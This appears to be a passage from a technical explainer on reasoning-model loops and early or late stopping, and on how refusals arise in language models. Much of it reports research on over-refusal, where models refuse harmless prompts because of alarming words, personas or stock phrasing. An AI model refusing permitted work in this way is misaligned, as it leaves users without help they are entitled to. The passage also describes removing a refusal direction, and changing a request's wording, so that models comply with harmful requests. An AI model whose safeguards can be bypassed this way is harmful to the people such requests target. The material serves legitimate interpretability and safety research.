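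Now suppose the model cannot tell the situations apart. It has to use the same probabilities in all of them: $q_0$ for the easy step and $q_1,\dots,q_n$ for the hard ones. Its average training loss is

$$\ell = -p\log q_0-\frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

The probabilities must add up to 1. Minimising the loss under that constraint, with a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$, gives

$$\frac{p}{q_0}=\mu \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1-p}{n\,q_i}=\mu$$

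so $q_0=p/\mu$ and $q_i=(1-p)/(n\mu)$. Adding up all the probabilities gives $1/\mu$, which must equal 1. Therefore

$$q_0=p,\qquad q_i=\frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p=0.3$, the training text takes the right hard step 70% of the time, so greedy decoding from a perfect copy would always make progress. But a model that can't distinguish between five hard steps gives each one $0.7/5=0.14$ and the easy step 0.3, so greedy decoding picks the easy step. If that step leads back to the same situation, greedy decoding keeps picking it. Three indistinguishable hard steps are enough to cause this loop, because $0.7/3$ is less than 0.3.

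More training data would not help this model, since these probabilities already minimise its loss. To improve, it would have to learn to tell the situations apart. The proposition describes an extreme case, and a real model can usually tell them apart to some degree.

The researchers checked the idea on an artificial task. A start point leads to a junction, and five separate paths lead from the junction to five end points, one of which is the goal. The training walks move towards the goal with probability 0.7 at each point and go back to the start with probability 0.3. Only the choice at the junction is hard. A small Transformer trained on these walks shuttled between the start and the junction under greedy decoding and reached the goal 5.48% of the time, when choosing a path at random would succeed 20% of the time. With shorter paths, the model learned the right choice and the loops disappeared.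 (These are corrected figures. The first version of the paper mishandled the padding in its artificial training data, and the researchers retrained the models.)

Something similar seems to happen in real traces. On one AIME problem, the 1.5-billion-parameter student kept restating how the problem forms two-letter words. The researchers cut the trace where the final loop began and sampled 50 continuations from the student and 50 from its teacher at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's contained a key insight. This fits the account, though it does not show that the student was confusing several specific steps.

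### Why a higher temperature only partly helps

Model providers often recommend a fairly high temperature to avoid loops, and Pipis and colleagues found that looping fell as the temperature rose. In the worked example, however, a higher temperature barely helps the model take the right step. At a temperature of 1, the model takes that step 14% of the time, when it should do so 70% of the time. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers the chance of the easy step from 30% to about 23%, but raises the chance of the right one only to about 15%. However high the temperature goes, the chance of the right step cannot exceed one in six, because there are six steps to choose from.

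The model therefore gets out of the loop, but its outputs are longer than necessary. In a version of the artificial task whose training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, the model's outputs at a temperature of 1 averaged 67.4 tokens, 2.74 times the 24.6 that a perfect learner would have averaged. It also solved only about 72% of the tasks within the token limit, while the teacher solved nearly all of them.

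The second mechanism in the paper needs no hard step. The researchers changed the training walks so that they chose among the five paths at random and started over after a wrong one. Each path at the junction then has a correct probability of 20%, and the model learned these probabilities with small errors. But the errors persisted between visits, and the same path had the highest probability on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. Under greedy decoding, a slight preference for one path is enough to send the model down it repeatedly, and the model reached the goal only 44% of the time.

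A higher temperature works well here. Accuracy rose to about 99% at the positive temperatures tested, and at a temperature of 1 the outputs were about as long as the teacher's (29.56 tokens against 29.92). Greedy decoding also stopped repeating paths altogether when the training walks slightly favoured untried paths. If a higher temperature removes a model's loops but leaves its outputs much longer than a stronger model's, the cause is probably closer to the hard-step account.

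### Loops that reinforce themselves

Once a model has repeated a passage several times, the repetition makes another copy more likely. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this by making one in a thousand training walks an endless loop. These loops were too rare to change how the model began an output, but once it had looped for a while, the probability of looping again climbed towards 1.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, studied this in larger models with LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks likely to cause loops, such as long division to hundreds of digits, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes. They distinguish numerical loops, where a model repeats digits, from statement loops, where it repeats sentences. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped on 62% of the tasks. Two commercial models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, looped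 on about 5% when reasoning. Hardly any of the models looped on more than 10% of the AIME problems, so testing only on ordinary benchmarks may miss the fault.

When a model starts to loop, it becomes nearly certain of each next token. Duan and colleagues trace this to attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. The models they examined gave most weight to the beginning of the text and to the most recent tokens. When the recent tokens are all repeats, they get still more weight, which makes another repeat more likely.

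They found no clear link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Across the 8-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, the total looping rate was flat, at 29%, 27% and 31%, but statement loops fell from 10.4% to 4.3% while numerical loops rose from 18.9% to 26.4%. The AIME loops that Pipis and colleagues describe are mostly repeated statements, so the two studies may agree about statement loops.

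### Predicting a loop before it starts

In the statement loops Duan and colleagues examined, the meaning repeated before the wording did. They grouped sentences by their hidden states and found that the model was already cycling through the same few groups while each sentence still looked new. Words such as "But" and "Wait" also became unusually common just before the text began to repeat.

They used this to build a warning system. A linear probe gives each sentence $i$ a score $x_i$ for how much its hidden state resembles a loop, and a running total adds up how far the scores exceed a normal level $r$:

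$$S_i=\max(0,\;S_{i-1}+x_i-r)$$

Suppose $r$ is 0.2 and five sentences score −0.8, 0.1, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1. The total stays at 0 for the first two sentences, then rises to 1.0, 1.7 and 2.6. If the alarm requires a total above 1.5 for two sentences in a row, so that one odd sentence would not set it off, it goes off at the fifth sentence.

Across eight models, the system caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before the text began to repeat, with an average lead of more than 1,300 tokens. It also raised a false alarm on 24% to 34% of normal outputs, which is a serious problem where loops are rare. The test sets had roughly equal numbers of looping and normal outputs. If only 50 of 1,000 outputs were going to loop, a system with 74% detection and 28% false alarms would catch 37 of them and wrongly flag 266 others, so only about one in eight flagged outputs would be a real loop. The system is better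 suited to tasks known to cause loops, or to triggering something harmless such as a second attempt.

### Measuring late ending

To measure overthinking on a question that has an answer, a tester needs to know where the model could have stopped. *TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the earliest point in the trace at which the reasoning reaches the model's final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If a 1,000-token trace first reaches its final answer after 300 tokens, the remaining 70% comes after the point where the model could have stopped. The definition does not work for the gapped pencil problem, where a long trace may never reach an answer.

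Searching the text for the answer is unreliable. In the pencil problem, a search for "4" also matches "24 pupils". Nagle and colleagues tried pattern matching, found many false matches, and switched to a language model that reads the trace and marks the passage where the answer first follows from the reasoning. When they cut traces at that passage and made the model answer, it was about as accurate as with the full traces.

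This measure is made in hindsight, so it tends to make checking look wasteful. If a model writes "4", tests it and confirms it, the tokens in the test count as late. On another problem, the same habit may catch a mistake, and then counting starts only at the corrected answer. A high late share therefore shows how many tokens someone with perfect foresight could have saved, which is more than any real method could save.

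A final answer can also run on after its natural end. *TD-DPO* (2026) tests for this by giving the model a question with a complete reference answer, then recording the stop token's probability at the end of that answer and at each of the next 16 tokens of greedy output. A model that has learned where answers end should give the stop token a high probability early on. In the paper's experiments on conversations about autism care, preference training with DPO lowered this probability from its level after supervised fine-tuning. The stop token's average probability is also useful for checking whether a commercial provider is lengthening outputs to raise the bill. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) found that the methods it examined for doing this sharply reduced that average.

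### Ending the reasoning from outside

If a trace often contains its answer long before it ends, software could detect the answer and end the trace there. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this with a probe in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*. They split each trace where words such as "wait" and "alternatively" mark a new attempt, then had Gemini 2.0 Flash extract the intermediate answer from each part and compare it with the true one. The probe learned to predict whether each intermediate answer was correct from the hidden state at the end of its part.

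On mathematics problems like those in their training data, the probes had AUCs above 0.7, and above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME. Ending the trace once the probe's score was high enough reduced the number of tokens by up to 24% with no loss of accuracy. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the probe could predict whether an answer would be right before the model had written it. The probe's accuracy was about 65% after the first tenth of an attempt and 79% at the end.

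The probes transferred poorly between subjects. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on GSM8K had an AUC of 0.80 on harder mathematics problems but 0.56 on logic puzzles. Even a probe trained on the puzzles reached only 0.67. Some probes still ranked answers well on new data but gave badly calibrated scores, which is a problem here because the software needs a cut-off.

Nagle and colleagues instead predicted whether the final answer had already appeared. Their classifier is a copy of the model's last layer, retrained to make a yes/no prediction at every token, and the software ends the reasoning trace when most of the last ten predictions are yes. This shortened traces by 14% to 55% on average, depending on the benchmark, and on 14 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark no competing method did better on both length and accuracy. It also cut the average response time of Qwen3-8B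 on mathematics problems from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds. Again, the method worked less well on unfamiliar subjects. A classifier trained only on programming problems let the model write 96% of its usual trace on science questions. This failure is fairly safe because it wastes tokens but does not cut off useful reasoning.

*When Is Thinking Enough?* (Xiang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to decide when a model should stop reasoning without using a probe. Whenever the model writes a word like "Wait", the software pauses it, shows it the question and the trace so far in a separate prompt, and asks it to score from 0 to 100 whether the reasoning is sufficient. The trace ends only if the score is 100. On Qwen3 models of three sizes, this made outputs 28.9% to 34.9% shorter and changed average accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.4 points. On programming problems, it more than halved output length.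 Developers can also train the model with rewards that favor shorter reasoning.

### Finding out whether a model ends too early

Methods that shorten traces can also cut them too short, so the same studies contain evidence on premature ending. When Xiang and colleagues used a prompt that made the model skip its reasoning, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 81.9% to 70.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 84.7% to 71.6% for the 32-billion one. The loss depended heavily on difficulty, with the larger model losing less than 2 points on GSM8K and 25 on a set of contest problems. Accuracy also dropped when they lowered the score that the model had to give before its trace could end. Nagle and colleagues found large losses with a rival method that stops when several intermediate answers in a row agree, which suggests that a model can settle on a wrong answer for a while before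 correcting it.

Most of this evidence comes from traces that researchers cut short. Models can also end too soon on their own, as in the translation systems that put too much probability on short outputs. *The Devil is in the EOS* describes an earlier experiment that points to one cause. A model trained to match brackets without a stop token could handle sequences up to ten times longer than those in its training data. A model trained with the stop token apparently learned to track length and end where its training examples had ended. Such a model would do well on test items of familiar length and fail on longer ones, so the test should include some problems that need more steps than usual.

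Another version of the fault appeared in the artificial task from Pipis and colleagues. At a temperature of 0, the model often went back and forth between the start and the junction, then ended its output without choosing a path. The non-termination ratio would count this as a success because the output ended.

The most direct test is to block the end marker. Each time the model tries to end its reasoning, the software makes it write another few hundred tokens, and the tester compares accuracy with and without the extra reasoning. If the extra reasoning corrects many more answers than it spoils, the model was ending early. The tester needs to run this on every problem, because extending only the wrong answers would hide cases where more reasoning makes a right answer wrong.

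### Whether the model or an outside reader can tell

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is right but fail to use this information. The second claim is well supported, because closing the models' traces sooner did not reduce accuracy, as it would have if the models already ended them at the right time. The first claim is harder to establish. The probe may partly detect how easy the problem is, or whether the model endorses its answer, as Lu found with other correctness probes. It also learned from labels that the model never had.

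An outside reader may be able to tell from the text alone, without the hidden states, whether the answer has appeared in a trace. Nagle and colleagues found that the words in a trace change after that point, with "hmm" and "okay" becoming rarer and "another" more common. A probe on a trace therefore needs a text-only baseline, as does a probe on freely written answers.

The scoring method from Xiang and colleagues comes closer to the model's own judgement because the model scores its own trace. But it does so in a separate prompt, where it reads the trace like any other text, and the software then closes the trace. Another model might score the trace equally well. A tester can check this by comparing the two models only on the traces where they disagree, as Ashuach and colleagues did with correctness probes.

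None of these methods measures the model's own decision to stop, which depends on how the score of the marker that closes the trace compares with the score of the most likely next word. A tester with access to the raw scores can subtract one from the other at the end of each sentence and measure how well the difference separates sentences before the answer from sentences after it. Comparing the AUC of this difference with a probe's gives the same three diagnoses that Villuri and colleagues used for yes/no answers: the signal is miscalibrated, concealed or absent. A miscalibrated signal may only need a different cut-off, and a concealed one needs software that reads the hidden states. If the signal is absent but a second model can still mark the right place from the text, stopping there depends on the second model.

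## Finding what sets off a refusal

A model that refuses the frozen-program question usually ends its output in the right place, after a sentence or two, but it wrongly begins an apology instead of an answer. Researchers look for the cause in the hidden state just before the first token of the response and in the training examples that taught the model to refuse.

### Computing a refusal direction

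In 2024, Arditi and colleagues argued in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction in a model's hidden states largely controls whether it refuses. To find such a direction, researchers collect prompts that call for refusal and prompts that call for an answer. They record the hidden state at the same position for each prompt, average each set, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1:

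$$r = \frac{\mu_{\text{refuse}}-\mu_{\text{answer}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{refuse}}-\mu_{\text{answer}}\rVert}$$

Steering then either adds a multiple of this direction to a hidden state $x$ or removes the part of $x$ that lies along it:

$$x' = x+\alpha r \qquad\text{or}\qquad x' = x-(x\cdot r)\,r$$

Suppose hidden states have only two numbers, and the averages are (4, 5) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives $r$ = (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt with hidden state (2, 1) has a component of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along $r$, close to the harmless average of 1.4. Adding $5r$ gives (5, 5), whose component is 7, beyond the harmful average of 6.4. Removing the component from (2, 1) gives (0.8, −0.6). In Arditi and colleagues' experiments, adding the direction made models refuse harmless prompts, and removing it made them refuse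 fewer harmful ones.

The difference between the average hidden states of two sets of prompts reflects everything that distinguishes the sets. If the harmful prompts contain more violent words, the direction partly represents violent words. *Which Words a Model Fears* measured that part separately by appending 24 alarming words to each of 96 prompts and matching each alarming word with a neutral one of the same length, such as "garden" for "bomb". Subtracting the neutral hidden state from the alarming one and averaging the results gave a direction that reflects only the word, because the request was the same on both sides. Adding this direction still raised refusal in all eight models tested, while random directions of the same size raised it by at most 2 points. An irrelevant word can therefore shift the hidden state in a way that produces refusals.

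### More than one direction

Models refuse for different reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters. The prompts included harmful requests, requests for professional advice, questions with missing details, requests that treat the model as a person, and harmless questions that sound harmful.

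Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, the model analysed most closely, most pairs of directions scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to 0. The safety-related directions resembled one another more than they resembled the directions for missing details or missing abilities.

Yet steering along any of these directions had almost the same effect. With strong steering, Gemma 2 9B refused at least 92% of both the prompts that called for refusal and the harmless ones. Differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses nearly everything, but the two rates also rose together at weaker settings. Turning refusal up or down in this way does not help a model tell the frozen-program question from the weapon request.

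The choice of direction mostly affected the wording of the refusal. Directions derived from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while those derived from harmful requests produced warnings about safety or the law. Joad and colleagues explain this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. Some features were active in many kinds of refusal, and others in only one or two. Different directions would then be different mixtures of features, with some features in common.

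Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the prompts that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. So refusing the incomplete pencil problem probably depends on more than the mechanism behind refusing the weapon request.

### Familiar names and invented answers

When a model lacks a fact, recognising the name in the question can affect whether it says so. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features, many of which people can interpret, and identified which features contributed to a given output. They then checked their findings by strengthening or weakening those features in the original model.

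The model was asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. It did not recognise the name, so it apologised and wrote that it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant switched this group on, so declining seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened it.

In the Michael Jordan question, features for known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball". Strengthening the known-answer features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, and once chess. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified".

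This arrangement fails when the model knows a name but not the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he did not write. Some of the known-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and weakening them enough made the model decline. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and a co-author of the study, it declined without any intervention. A familiar name is thus a surface cue, since it shows that the model has seen text about a person, but that text may not contain the answer.

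Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also had to intervene strongly compared with the features' normal activity, and strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025) adds separate evidence by identifying directions that mark whether a model recognises an athlete or a film. Steering along them made a model decline questions about known names or invent facts about unknown ones.

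A tester can separate recognition from knowledge with four questions:

| | Familiar name | Unfamiliar name |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Which sport did Michael Jordan play? | Michael Batkin plays chess on Sundays. What does he play on Sundays? |
| Not answerable | What did Michael Jordan eat for breakfast on 3 March 1987? | Which sport does Michael Batkin play? |

A model that relies on the name will tend to make up an answer about breakfast and may decline the chess question, even though the prompt contains the answer to it.

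### What knowledge refusals and safety refusals share

A language model can reply "I can't help with that" both to a question about an invented person and to a request for someone's private details. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether these two kinds of refusal have a common mechanism. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, keeping the topic and format the same within each set. For example, in the template "How can I find the phone number for [target]?", the target could be a museum that does not exist (a knowledge refusal), a real museum (its answerable partner), a private individual (a safety refusal) or a public help desk (its harmless partner).

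Son and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state of the answerable prompts from that of the refused prompts they were paired with, separately for each kind of refusal. They did this in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and in versions of those models with extra training in both kinds of refusal. The cosine similarity between the knowledge direction and the safety direction was 0.70 to 0.79, higher than most of the similarities that Joad and colleagues found. Matching the prompts by topic and format may explain part of the gap. Son and colleagues also reported the similarity at the layer where the two directions agreed best, which makes a high number more likely.

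They describe the shared part as dominant because each direction had a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto a common direction halfway between the two. This figure follows directly from the cosine. If two directions have cosine $c$, each has a projection of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

onto the halfway direction, which gives 0.92 for a cosine of 0.70 and 0.95 for 0.79. Two unrelated directions at right angles would still score 0.71. The cosine is the better number to quote, and it does show a large overlap.

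The overlap was uneven when they trained probes on one kind of refusal and tested them on the other. These are the accuracies across the six models, where guessing gives 0.5:

| Probe trained on | Tested on knowledge refusals | Tested on safety refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge refusals | 0.95–0.96 | 0.58–0.63 |
| Safety refusals | 0.80–0.86 | 0.82–0.86 |

A probe trained on safety refusals worked about as well on knowledge refusals as on safety refusals, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals failed almost completely on safety refusals. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals depend more on the shared component, while knowledge refusals depend more on whether the question has an answer. The Batkin example suggests a simpler possible explanation. Many knowledge prompts contain an invented name, so a probe trained on them could score well by detecting unfamiliar names, which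 would not help it with harmful requests. The scores are accuracies, so a badly placed cut-off could also account for some of the drop.

The two kinds of refusal separated sharply only in the last layers. Son and colleagues converted the directions into token scores. The shared direction raised the scores of words such as "sorry" and lowered those of "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" from ones such as "illegal" and "privacy". They conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then selects the reason. Steering mostly supported this, with a strong effect in Llama and a small one in Gemma.

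The results cover only the sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended, so they describe clear cases and not mistakes. The study did not test whether training one kind of refusal changes the other. The overlap makes that likely enough that a developer who trains a model to refuse fewer harmless requests should check whether it still abstains on the gapped pencil problem.

### How harmless phrases become triggers

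Safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals, but most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video. Training a model to refuse this request links refusal with faking a testimonial, but also with "create a video" and "Can you help me". The paper calls these harmless phrases refusal triggers.

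GPT-4o removed the harmful part of each training request and kept the rest as the trigger. A request for help stealing documents from a locked filing cabinet became a question about retrieving documents from an office filing cabinet legally and securely. GPT-4o then reworded each trigger at three levels, each less similar to the original. The last level was as general as "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment."

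They tested these prompts on two models before and after safety training. One was a version of Llama 3 whose makers had removed most of its refusals, which they trained with ordinary SFT. The other was Llama 2, which they trained with a variant of SFT that puts a short agreeable opening before each refusal. The training mixed refusals with examples of helpful answers, and the helpful examples had four times the weight. These are the shares of prompts that the models refused:

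| Prompt | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Light paraphrase | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| Some details removed | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| General intent only | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

The models refused less often when the wording was further from the training requests, as the account predicts. About half of the drop in Llama 2 was already present before training, so the new triggers cannot have caused that half. Most of the remaining drop came at the last level, where the prompts also became vaguer. In a version of the experiment with no helpful examples, Llama 3 refused 96% to 100% of prompts at every level, so it had learned to refuse almost everything.

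The remedy follows from the diagnosis. Developers usually add general helpful examples to safety training, but these look nothing like the harmful requests, so a model can learn to answer one style and refuse the other. Xue and colleagues turned the triggers into 248 harmless training examples with helpful answers, and compared them with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction set. These are the results for the Llama 3 model:

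| Measure | Before safety training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K school maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database queries refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Koala general requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| OR-Bench-Hard look-alikes refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| SORRY-Bench harmful requests answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

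The model trained with general examples would probably have refused the complete pencil problem. The matched examples nearly fixed that with about a hundredth of the data, and a Qwen2.5 model showed the same pattern. They helped much less with the hard look-alikes, and the model also answered harmful requests more often. Xue and colleagues write that their method brought refusals below the starting level, but in their results refusals are at or above that level on every harmless set. They also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so all these rates are approximate.

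### Stock refusal sentences

The refusals in the training data matter as well as the requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each training refusal into a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the explanation after it. They trained four base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, changing only which parts of the refusals they kept. They then measured how many of XSTest's harmless look-alikes each model answered, and how many harmful requests from a set called MaliciousInstruct:

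| Refusals in the training data | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless answered | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful answered | Mistral 7B, harmless answered | Mistral 7B, harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then explanation | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Stock sentence only | 48% | 2% | 56% | 1% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |
| Explanation that names the requested action | 80% | 5% | 83% | 8% |

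Dropping the stock sentence from the training refusals nearly doubled the share of harmless questions that the Llama model answered. The model trained on full refusals declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the one trained only on explanations gave instructions. Moving the stock sentence to the end of the refusal had much of the same benefit, raising the share of harmless questions the Llama model answered from 39% to 60%.

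Kim and Kim conclude that stock sentences make models rely on superficial cues. This may be because the same sentence follows every harmful request, so the model can learn to produce it in response to any feature those requests share, including alarming words. An explanation of why counterfeiting is illegal fits only a request about counterfeiting. The position effect is also consistent with how models write, since the rest of an answer tends to follow from an opening apology.

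The drawback was that the models answered a few more harmful requests, up to 8% in the Mistral model. On four harder sets of adversarial prompts, models trained on explanations alone were about as safe as those trained on full refusals. The training sets were small, and developers of commercial models use far more safety data, so it is uncertain how much those models would benefit.

Refusals are harder to count when they contain no stock phrases. The model trained on explanations answered a request about blowing up a house by saying that doing so was illegal and dangerous. It didn't apologize, so a search for apologies would miss this refusal. Many current models refuse in a similar way. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons for its refusals 92% of the time, while the older GPT-4o gave a bare refusal 92% of the time. A phrase search that worked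 on GPT-4o may therefore undercount refusals by newer models.

### Single words and personas

A model may refuse a harmless prompt because of a single word. *Which Words a Model Fears* took prompts from OR-Bench-Hard that a model had refused and replaced one influential word in each with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points across the eight models. Replacing an unimportant word changed refusals by at most 2 points.

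They also tested the reverse, using 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. Appending one of the ten words that pushed hardest towards refusal raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points more than appending a neutral word. A person might also hesitate over a question that ended in a slur, and in 98.6% of the refusals the response treated the extra word as part of the request, so the refusals weren't purely a reaction to surface wording.

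The words that most strongly triggered refusals were sexual terms, slurs and names of violent crimes. On harmless prompts, "bomb" ranked only at the 70th percentile of the vocabulary. A test built only around words such as "kill" and "bomb" could therefore miss a model's worst triggers. The ranking also differs between models, so a list made for one model is only a rough guide to another.

Personas can also raise false refusals. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told 16 open models to answer as people of various races, religions, genders and disabilities on three classification tasks. On average, the models refused 14.7% of the time when rating how offensive a text was, but only 1.4% when judging whether one sentence followed from another. Averaged over the tasks, they refused most often as a Black person (14.7%) and least often as an able-bodied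 person (4.2%). The choice of model and task mattered more than the persona. False refusals had almost disappeared in the newest Llama and Qwen models tested, but increased between the first and second generations of Gemma.

In contrast to the evidence for surface cues, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) reports a two-by-two test in which refusal tracked whether a request was harmful far more than whether it contained alarming words. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 100% of harmful requests without such words and 59% of harmless requests with them. For SmolLM2, the figures were 59% and 12%. Wording probably matters most when a model is already close to refusing, which is where sets such as OR-Bench-Hard test its effect.

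### Whether a model can predict its own refusals

If a model could say in advance which requests it would refuse, a tester could find its triggers by asking. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then sent the same requests in a new conversation. Each request came in three wordings. Gondil grouped the requests by how often the model actually refused them. These are the shares of correct predictions:

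| Requests | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% |
| Refused 0–20% of the time | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| Refused 20–40% of the time | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| Refused 60–80% of the time | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| Refused 80–100% of the time | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |

The high overall accuracy is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because an outsider could also guess that a model will refuse a clearly harmful request and answer a clearly safe one. Predictions were much worse on borderline requests, the ones a tester would most want to know about.

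The test itself causes part of the drop. Each request had three wordings, and the model refused requests in the middle groups once or twice out of three, so making the same prediction each time would be right at most two thirds of the time. The Claude models did a little better than that, and the other two roughly matched it or fell short. Having only three responses per request also weakens Gondil's conclusion that refusals are rarely ambiguous. That conclusion rests on the near absence of requests that a model refused 40% to 60% of the time, a rate that three responses can hardly produce.

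Llama predicted nearly all its consistent refusals, but it also predicted that it would refuse many requests it went on to answer. Most of its errors were of this second kind, which resembles a misplaced cut-off more than a missing signal. GPT-5.2's confidence ratings were little help in identifying its errors, since it gave the highest rating to 80% of its wrong predictions.

Models also struggle to predict how a change of wording will affect them. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested 18 models on questions about their own behaviour in mathematics, coding, safety and fairness. To rule out easy successes, they subtracted the score of a rule that always predicts the model's most common behaviour. The remaining scores were positive but modest. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that a short misleading addition to a maths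 problem would not change their answer. The addition changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten trials and Gemini's in all ten. Training improved the predictions, but Zeng and colleagues found no consistent sign that the models gained special access to their own workings.

A model may misclassify its own refusals. In *CT0* (2026), a language model specialised for cybersecurity judged its own responses and missed 48.9% of its refusals. A small classifier attached to the same model detected them with an AUC of 0.996. This result comes from one specialised model, but it is a good reason to have something other than the tested model label the responses.

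## Finding why a familiar form of words can suppress a refusal

Surface cues can also suppress refusals. A model may refuse the weapon request in one wording and comply with it in another, even though both ask for the same thing. A likely reason is that post-training covers only some of the ways people phrase a request, so the model learns to base its refusals partly on phrasing.

### Grammar as a cue

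Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested this idea for grammar. They define a syntactic template as a sequence of parts of speech that occurs often in a body of text. "Where is Paris located?" has the sequence adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. A template $t$ becomes a misleading cue when it is much more common in one subject area $d$ than in the data as a whole:

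$$P(t \mid d) \gg P(t)$$

If 30% of geography questions in the training data contained this sequence, but only 1% of all questions did, a model could learn to name a country whenever the sequence appeared.

To separate grammar from meaning, they wrote prompts in five settings:

| Setting | Keeps the grammar | Keeps the meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Yes | Yes | "Where is Paris located?" |
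| Synonym | Yes | Yes | "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" |
| Antonym | Yes | No | "Where is Paris undefined?" |
| Scrambled | Yes | No | "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" |
| Paraphrase | No | Yes | "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" |

They then trained OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples made from Wikipedia facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each kind of fact had its own template. Afterwards the models completed facts using either the usual template or one from another subject area. These are the ranges of accuracy across the three models:

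| Setting | Usual template | Another area's template |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.92–0.94 | 0.40–0.51 |
| Synonym | 0.91–0.93 | 0.40–0.43 |
| Antonym | 0.90–0.93 | 0.41–0.56 |
| Scrambled | 0.13–0.24 | 0.24–0.27 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53–0.84 | 0.44–0.63 |

Changing the template lowered scores by 0.37 to 0.54 in the first three settings, and larger models did no better. Prompts with the opposite meaning scored about as well as the originals.

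The design makes this result easy to get, though. Shaib and colleagues worded all the templates neutrally, as statements that one thing is associated with another, so that the words would give no hint of the subject. The template was then almost the only clue to which kind of fact was expected, so a model that relied on it was not overriding the meaning. In one test, a model was given a sentence about what the United Kingdom is associated with and completed it with "England", which was an error because the expected answer was "London".

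The scrambled prompts also weaken the grammar explanation. The paper opens with a model that answers "France" to the nonsense question about Paris, but scrambled prompts scored only 0.13 to 0.24 in the experiment. If the order of the parts of speech were enough, the scrambled prompts should have scored as well as the originals. The models seem to need some of the familiar words as well.

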